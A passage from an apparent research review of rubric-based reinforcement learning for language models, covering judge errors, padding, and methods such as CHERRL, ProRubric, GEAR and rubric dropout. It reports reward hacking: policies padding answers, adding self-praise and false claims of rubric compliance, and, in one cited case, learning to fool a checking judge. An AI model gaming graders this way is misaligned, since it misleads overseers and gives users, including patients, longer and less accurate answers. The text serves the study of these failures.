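Partial satisfaction was common even though the grading instructions allowed credit only if every part of a criterion held. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. Grading the whole rubric in one call could have encouraged a halo effect, but that probably wasn't the main cause, because grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

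In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied the extreme case, which they call vacuous credit, where the judge gives credit although the required information or action is entirely absent. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

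Fan and Yoon tested how much credit depends on content, using 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer. It removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion from one copy, and only generic statements that didn't help meet it from the other. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the copies without the required content, compared with 93.1% of the copies without the generic statements. For the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit surprisingly little. Some of the original answers may already have lacked that content, leaving GPT-5.5 nothing relevant to delete. That would make the test a poorer measure of how judges respond to deletion, but it would be further evidence that they credit answers without the required content.

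In training runs with Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, the reward from either of these judges rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge rate each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. They use the lowest of the three ratings as the score for that criterion. They also revise the wording and weights of criteria during training.

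On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of that gap may come from GRPO being a weak baseline, since Dr. GRPO came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the full method. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's HealthBench-Hard accuracy score from 13.02 to 11.80. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

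Their reward also discourages padding that really does meet more criteria. They multiply the rubric score by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose padding raises an answer's rubric score from 0.60 to 0.80 but lowers $Q$ from 1 to 0.5. The reward is then $0.80\times0.75=0.60$, the same as without the padding. Every version in their ablation kept this factor, so we don't know how much it contributed.

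A policy can also try to persuade the judge directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. A keyword search flagged 3,082 such answers, with an average rubric score of 0.83. Late in that run, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between answers within those groups.

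These claims can themselves make answers worse. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with the Rubric-ARM reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed compliance with the instructions. The untrained model ended 10 answers this way, and one of them claimed compliance. The trained policy also failed 63% of the instructions about capitalisation, largely because of text it had added around the answer. But policies trained with other rubric rewards in the same study rarely praised themselves, so training on rubrics doesn't always have this effect.

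### A bonus planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't observe an answer's true quality, and a judge may have several biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a controlled environment that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge grades the answer against its rubric, and this score serves as the clean reward. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present.

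Qwen3-4B was trained with four kinds of bonus on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts from HealthBench. Hacking is considered to have begun when the bonus has opened a clear gap between the total reward and the clean reward, and the feature it rewards has become common in the highest-scoring answers. Hacking began in six of the eight runs. The scores below come from IFBench, an instruction-following test, and from HealthBench.

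| Bonus | Hacking began, instruction following | IFBench score | Hacking began, medicine | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| No bonus | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | step 116 | 27.3 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Warm closing phrases | never | – | step 68 | 43.2 |
| A set format | step 301 | 27.3 | never | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 | step 460 | 36.1 |

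Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm in both fields. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how often a feature occurred in successful answers early in training. If a feature was common in those answers, ordinary learning made it more common even before the policy responded to the bonus. The six runs broadly fit this explanation, though their order doesn't match it exactly. The two runs without hacking may have been too short, since the features they rewarded were rare in those fields.

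CHERRL was built to study biased judges and doesn't compare counting with other ways of combining criteria, but its bonus is added to the score just as another criterion's points would be. The second judge may be right that the answer contains self-praise. If the rubric's author had given 0.5 points for "states that the answer is complete and accurate", the policy would have earned true credit for the same useless sentence. Most real criteria are much more sensible, but they can have a similar effect when a policy meets too many of them.

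### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

The most important result for counting comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the final policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

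The preferences also conflicted on individual prompts. Excluding ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict in both comparisons. On 304 of them, the majority preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. The opposite happened on only eight.

When the models judged without rubrics, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes for the same policy on HealthBench prompts.

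| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. However, the judges were instructed to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, which biased the comparison somewhat. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it describes the same fault the researchers suspected. A preference test with doctors or patients who weren't given this hint would be more convincing.

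Part of the decline still came from false credit. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one removed more than half of the loss in overall quality in both fields, reducing it from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. (These figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone.) Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

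On HealthBench prompts, overall quality declined much less. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but this can't explain the ratings in the last column, because the judges saw no rubric and the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics. A simpler explanation is length, since the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters on the RubricHub prompts but only to 3,400 on HealthBench.

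The HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 over the same run, while the ratings without a rubric fell slightly. Because HealthBench also adds up criteria, its rise can't show that training improved the answers overall. It can still show that the weak judge led to worse results than the strong one.

### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

A likely reason for the reversal is the kind of criteria rubrics contain. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as errors or invented details. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts, and measured how many points the policy earned from each kind before and after training.

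| Criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
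| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight didn't fit either group. The largest gains were on criteria for including safety disclaimers and mentioning a topic, which a model can meet without knowing much about the case. Gains were much smaller on criteria for specific facts, which are harder to get right. The policy met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria as before, but the safety rating fell slightly.

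Under these weights, a policy gains more from unhelpful additions than it loses. Improvement on presence-based criteria raised the average rubric score by about 13.4 points out of 100, while decline on absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is easier to foresee the facts an answer should include than the faults it might have.

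The policy also has to write its answer without seeing the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the rubric to the untrained model, it earned 0.75 of the available credit in medicine, compared with 0.25 without it. Some of this gain is copying, since many criteria state the fact they require. But the gap suggests how much a policy could gain by guessing the criteria. As with the diagnoses in the theory section, a reward that never penalizes a wrong guess encourages the policy to name everything that might be in the rubric. This reading goes beyond what the experiment tested, but it would explain why the answers became both more complete and less relevant.

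Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer ($r=0.53$) and to make more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of presence-based criteria met (−0.01). Longer answers thus seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable. The number of absence-based criteria met had zero correlation with length.

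These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts, but they describe no adjustment for the stage of training. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated under this method, whether or not one affects the other. They say the analysis doesn't establish a cause. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

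Relying on model judges also leaves some uncertainty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes a case in which a policy trained against a reasoning model also learned to fool the stronger judge that was meant to check it. That risk is smaller here because, without the rubrics, the stronger judges preferred the untrained model, and the policy was not trained to look bad to them.

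Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They grouped each rubric's criteria into dimensions, and some dimensions consistently got worse as the total score rose. In one training run in *QUBRIC* (2026), answers grew 56% longer and used 114% more hedging language. The share of reasoning criteria met rose by 91 percentage points, while the share of prohibitions met (criteria about what an answer must not do) fell by 30 points. Both kinds of criterion had similar weights, so giving prohibitions more weight may not be enough if their total weight is still small or if they conflict with the rest of the rubric. When the researchers rewrote the questions together with the rubrics, results improved on every kind of criterion.

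*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar decline in clinical answers to adding up criteria rather than to a lack of prohibitions. Its judges, who had no rubric, preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so the decline may be limited to certain fields.

It is unclear whether rubrics need more absence-based criteria. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. But that score can rise while conciseness and accuracy fall, so it may not reflect the benefit of those criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the weights of the two kinds of criteria, or adding negative criteria aimed at particular faults, but they didn't train a policy with either change.

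## Experiments that change only how criteria are combined

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the drop in quality on rubrics that leave too many faults unmentioned. Another possible cause is adding up the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how the judge's verdicts are turned into a reward. The medical rubrics come from RubricHub, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues, and the policies are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained three times with most of the rewards to show how much the results vary between runs.

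They measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that no training reward included. These include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, graded both.

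With the additive reward, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When one user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

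### Equal pay for unequal effort

In a weighted sum, each criterion's contribution to the expected reward is its weight times the probability that the answer meets it. Suppose a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care has the same weight as a reminder to drink fluids. Making either one ten percentage points more likely adds the same amount to the expected reward. But the model can add the reminder to almost any answer. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't do reliably, so it will probably learn to add the reminder first.

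The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They made one edit at a time to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the additive reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning raised it by 1.1 points, and the other three edits had smaller effects. Naming only the general topic lowered the reward by 0.4, recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9.

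If these effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. Losing the key advice lowers the score so little partly because the rubrics are long. With about 30 criteria, an average one is worth only 3 points. Some of the original answers may also have failed the relevant criterion already.

### Credit for a group that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric (short for "protocol-level rubrics"), sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In a medical consultation, the stages might be ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a group's combined points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer meets it by avoiding the fault.

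We can apply this to the ibuprofen rubric from the first section. One group contains warning about bleeding (8 points), advising the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist (4) and avoiding the false reassurance (6). The second contains naming paracetamol (5) and giving the signs of bleeding (3). The mixed answer, which includes the dangerous falsehood, now scores 0 instead of 0.45, and its GRPO advantage falls from 0.12 to −1. Repeating the signs of bleeding in four different wordings no longer raises its score, because it still fails the second group by leaving out paracetamol. However, the thorough and short answers now tie at 18/26, or 0.69, because the thorough answer gets no credit for naming paracetamol without giving the signs of bleeding.

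To find the credit for a single criterion, let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and assume that these events are independent. If group $k$ has $W_k$ of the rubric's $W$ points, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_k \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{i\in k}p_i .$$

A small increase in $p_i$ therefore raises the reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j .$$

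The product includes every other criterion in the group, so making one criterion more likely raises the reward only to the extent that the others are likely to hold. Suppose the policy usually suggests a pharmacist and avoids the falsehood but rarely gives the warning. The last two columns show how many points out of 100 the policy gains from a 0.1 increase in each criterion's probability.

| Criterion | Current probability | Gain, additive | Gain, grouped |
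|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Suggests a doctor or pharmacist | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Avoids the false reassurance | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Grouping moves most of the incentive to the missing warning, but because the warning is unlikely, not because it is important. Within a group, improving on the least likely criterion always raises the reward the most, whatever its points, so a badly written or trivial criterion can block credit for everything else in its group.

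Large groups can also leave the policy with little to learn from. A policy that meets each of seven independent criteria with probability 0.7 meets all seven only 8% of the time, so in about half of all batches of eight answers, none would earn the group's points. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, all the answers in about two thirds of the batches received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those batches.

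In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues try to avoid such sparse rewards by preserving partial credit. Their best policy reached an accuracy of 0.502 on heart-related HealthBench questions, compared with 0.362 for the base model. But the policy also went through imitation training, so we can't tell how much the partial credit contributed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends writing rubrics so that each criterion tests the smallest unit that still means something, because splitting it further makes the reward worse.

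A conjunction can enforce only what the criteria mention, so ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains. In one training example, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, even if it describes whiplash perfectly. With an ordinary deduction, the policy could make up the loss by adding other material from the same group.

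Some failure clauses won't make answers shorter, though, because they require more text. In the same example, the communication group fails if the answer doesn't end with a summary of the main safety message. A clause like this may still help the patient.

The judge reads a rewritten paragraph for each group and returns one verdict, so the product above is only an idealised model of the reward. ProRubric therefore changes the wording of the criteria as well as how they are combined. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained with the original criteria, word for word, in the same groups.

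### Which changes helped

The table gives the 4B results in medicine. All the trained policies except the three marked ProRubric used the original criteria, though one reward changed the criteria's weights.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
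| One overall score for the rubric | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, graded credit | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, weak KL penalty | 27.9 ± 2.0 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
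| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 ± 0.7 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the original criteria is the cleanest test of the effect of how criteria are combined. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive training had lost, and the worst of its three runs (31.9) scored higher than the best additive run (28.4). In the test before training, grouping also changed the reward for naming an item from +7.3 to −0.3.

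Asking the judge for one overall score, with no groups or failure clauses, did slightly better. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. They compared it with explicit aggregation, the weighted sum of separate verdicts, and it did best overall, producing the 31% and 7% gains mentioned in the first section. They found that fixed weighted sums could be brittle but were easier to interpret. An overall score doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

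Strict conjunction doesn't seem essential either. With graded credit, where the judge gives each ProRubric group 0 to 3 points instead of a pass or fail, the result was almost the same. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the verdicts. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter and barely changed their appropriateness, but this doesn't show that length is harmless, because the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Better evidence is that appropriateness rose by about 9 points with the original criteria in groups and about 11 points with the overall score, while the answers stayed above 10,000 characters. When both policies had to answer within 2,048 tokens, a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric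 to the additive policy in 83% of the medical comparisons with a clear winner.

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed the credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but none of these changes helped. Similarly, in an ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Better weights can't do much if the policy can still make up for missing a heavily weighted criterion by meeting several light ones.

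A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. With the additive reward, a strong penalty preserved most of the original appropriateness but also prevented most of the gain in coverage. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5 with answers of 4,900 characters, while the additive reward reached only 27.9 and 27.7. A developer who wants to preserve appropriateness may do better with ProRubric and a weak KL penalty than with ProRubric alone.

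The best medical results in the study came from imitation. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on answers released with RubricHub, each chosen from six candidates for its highest rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. So choosing among a few answers by rubric score did not cause the damage that hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning did. However, imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5.1 points at 4B and 12.0 at 8B.

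### Where the improvement stops

ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points, and its answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The researchers explain that the reward still adds up the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Grouping only reduces the number of separately rewarded items, from about 30 to between two and five.

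The judges gave conflicting verdicts on whether ProRubric improves medical answers overall. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric over the untrained model in 67% of the comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, chose the untrained model in 80%. The measured damage from additive training also depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8.2 when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge.

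The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' labels. Its balanced F1 was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. On criteria about how complex a response should be, it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. This weakness matters here because the trained policies' answers differ so much from the untrained model's in length and detail.

The effect of additive training also varies by field. For this comparison, the judge used four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained 4B model, and then the rewards for two edits before training.

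| Field | Change, additive | Change, ProRubric | Additive reward for naming an item | Additive reward for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, naming an item earns no points because the criteria require things like derivations. But the policy can still earn points by adding correct material that nobody requested, which makes the answers less focused. In medicine, both kinds of addition earn points, and the drop is the largest.

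Writing is an exception that the researchers can't explain. Its incentives before training look much like those in dialogue, yet additive training made the answers more appropriate. Perhaps the untrained model had written too little. It scored 38.9 in writing, its lowest score in the four fields, so additions may have helped there, as more facts helped the sparse answers in Li and colleagues' experiments.

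Some tasks also call for breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests surveys of scientific literature, ProRubric scored lower than the additive reward (61.1 against 62.9) because its answers sometimes left out less common methods. Its average across all seven tests in the study was still higher, by 1.3 points at 4B and 1.8 points at 8B.

### Incomplete rubrics or additive scoring

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its results as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. If the same criteria, with the same wording, lead to better answers when the judge combines them differently, missing criteria can't be the whole cause. Grouping the original criteria shows this most clearly, and the result held at 8B, where grouping recovered 11.4 points.

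The overall score is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. A judge that rates the whole answer can apply standards that aren't in the rubric, and the test before training suggests that it did. Adding a needless high-risk test lowered the overall score by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade it. The same edit lowered the score by only 1.4 points when the original criteria were grouped. So part of the benefit of an overall score may come from the judge filling gaps in the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation would predict.

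Another experiment in the paper supports their explanation more directly. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. This raised appropriateness with every form of aggregation:

| Aggregation | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
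| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion gains 6 to 8 points, and replacing the additive reward gains 9 to 11. Making both changes gains nearly the sum of the two, which suggests that incomplete rubrics and additive scoring cause mostly separate damage. Even with both changes, appropriateness stays about 10 points below the untrained model's.

The researchers don't treat the added criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria in the final test. That is a fair reason not to credit ProRubric with the gain. But the gain fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, which predicts that answers improve once the rubric mentions the missing quality. The criterion also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so a developer who adds it as one of thirty equal criteria should expect a smaller gain.

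The criterion was also a crude measure of appropriateness. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding terms from the rubric raised this to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore discourages padding but does little to penalize answers that omit the main advice.

In science, changing the aggregation alone had little effect. Grouping the original criteria and using an overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria. Rewriting the criteria one by one without grouping them helped no more than these two changes. The abstract's claim that additive aggregation is "the weak point" therefore fits medicine and dialogue better than science.

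The control with new weights doesn't settle the dispute, because it didn't change the weights as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed. It mostly gave more weight to critical criteria rather than to criteria for avoiding faults, and it turned only 2.6% of the criteria, those about needless tests, into penalties. Nobody has yet compared the two explanations by adding a full set of criteria for avoiding faults under both additive and grouped scoring.

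### Prerequisites instead of groups

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some depend on others in only one direction. A list of bleeding symptoms is of limited use to a patient who doesn't know that the drugs can cause bleeding, while the warning is useful without the list. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph. Its method, GEAR, reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisites probably aren't met.

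Let $p_i$ be the judge's probability that criterion $i$ holds. The adjusted probability is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr),$$

where the product covers the prerequisites of $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion makes no sense without the other. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that an answer lists the symptoms but only 0.1 that it warns about the interaction. If the warning is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted probability is $0.9\times(0.1+0.9\times0.2)=0.25$. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

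Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards and averaged the scores over three tests, in medicine, writing and law.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same sum, with prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| All credit removed when a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

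Rewriting criteria to mention their prerequisites, while still adding up the scores, achieved about half of GEAR's gain (second row). This bears on the dispute over cause, since better wording and better aggregation both helped here too. A graph with randomly rearranged links scored slightly below the ordinary sum on the medical test, so the gain depends on which criteria GEAR connects.

Removing all credit for criteria whose prerequisite failed did worse than ignoring prerequisites. Conjunctive groups treat errors differently, which may explain why they helped and this rule did not. In a graph, one wrong verdict near the start can cancel credit for a whole chain of criteria, and Lv and colleagues used a small training judge (Qwen3-8B) that probably makes many mistakes. On 300 human-labelled cases, the rule kept 23% of the credit it should have kept, while GEAR kept 65%.

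All three tests score answers against rubrics, so they measure improvement in something like coverage. Human raters preferred GEAR's answers to those from models trained on the ordinary sum in 73% of comparisons, excluding ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would find them correct or suitably focused. GEAR also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

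### Changing which criteria count

Other methods keep the weighted sum but change which criteria affect training at a given time. *Rubric Dropout* removes randomly chosen criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion gets no reward at steps where that criterion is missing. But on average, random removal reduces every criterion's contribution by the same proportion. An easy criterion is therefore still worth as much relative to a hard one, although its reward is less predictable.

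The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Best" is the highest score from the stronger judge during training, and "late" is the average score from that judge over steps 400 to 600. False credit is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria omitted | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | False credit | Science, best | Science, late | False credit |
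|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score but slowed the decline after it. In science, stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout, since the best score without dropout was 10 points higher than the late average with it. To know when to stop, a developer would need a reliable judge to check the policy regularly. Dropping similar criteria together improved the late scores further at every model size. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the late score slightly lower than it was without dropout.

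These results are more about false credit than unhelpful additions, because the stronger judge also counts the criteria an answer meets. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the 2-point gain in medicine is uncertain.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that some of the policy's current answers meet and others don't. A weight based on variance is highest for criteria that about half of the answers meet. Weight may therefore shift from a difficult diagnosis that appears in one of eight answers to a disclaimer that appears in four.

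Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons with ordinary rubric rewards, measured by rubric reward and by the share of answers that met every required criterion. It also reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In the medical tests of *Rubric Dropout*, which used different data for training and testing, POW3R scored 27.0 late in training, below the ordinary reward's 28.2, and its false credit was 42.2%. The results are compatible if a model trained with POW3R learns a rubric faster and so also finds its weaknesses faster.

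Yazdani and colleagues found a smaller advantage for POW3R. Their own method, based on item response theory, beat the ordinary reward by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R was about 0.9 points ahead of the ordinary reward. Policies trained with their method also wrote shorter answers, with median lengths 10.6% to 47.9% below those from ordinary training. Padding is therefore a less likely explanation for that method's gain, though the scores still measure how many criteria the answers met.

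*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses saturation-aware scoring, where gains on one dimension of quality count for less once its score is high. Suppose each dimension contributes the square root of its points to the reward. Going from one point to two on safety adds 0.41, while going from eight to nine on communication adds only 0.17. The policy therefore gains less from collecting communication points while neglecting safety.

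Saturation, however, gives the most reward for the first few points on a dimension, which are often the easiest, while a conjunctive group gives all of its reward when the last missing criterion is met. Saturation should therefore prevent a policy from overdoing one dimension, but it may still encourage superficial treatment of all of them.

### Deductions for length

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that OpenAI now adjusts the final score to penalise longer answers, both in *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real chats with clinicians, and in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A model can no longer improve its result just by covering more criteria at greater length.

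In the 4B experiment, additive training raised coverage by 5.5 points and added about 8,700 characters per answer. A fairly small deduction, anything above 0.63 points per thousand extra characters, would have put the trained model below the untrained one. For ProRubric, which gained 8.4 points with 6,800 extra characters, the deduction would have to exceed 1.24 points per thousand.

Adding a length penalty to the training reward would address only part of the problem. If the penalty deducts one point per thousand characters, naming an item in 60 characters loses 0.06 points, far less than the 7.3 points it gained on average in the test before training. A careful explanation of the same item might be ten times as long and so lose ten times as many points. The penalty could therefore train a policy to replace explanations with bare names. It also deducts as much for a sentence telling a patient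 to call an ambulance as for an equally long reminder to drink fluids.

The run with half the length limit suggests the same thing, although a limit isn't quite the same as a gradual penalty. Its answers were much shorter than those from ordinary additive training, but their appropriateness was only 1.1 points higher. All the runs with a rubric judge in that study, including the additive ones, had a penalty for answers above 4,096 tokens. The penalty didn't prevent the decline, probably because most answers were shorter than that.

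## Experiments and audits where a model writes the criteria

A length deduction changes an answer's reward but not the rubric used to score it. Often a language model writes that rubric. If developers also train this rubric generator, its own reward can encourage it to pad the rubric, and a padded rubric distorts the reward for every answer scored with it.

### What a generator gains by writing more

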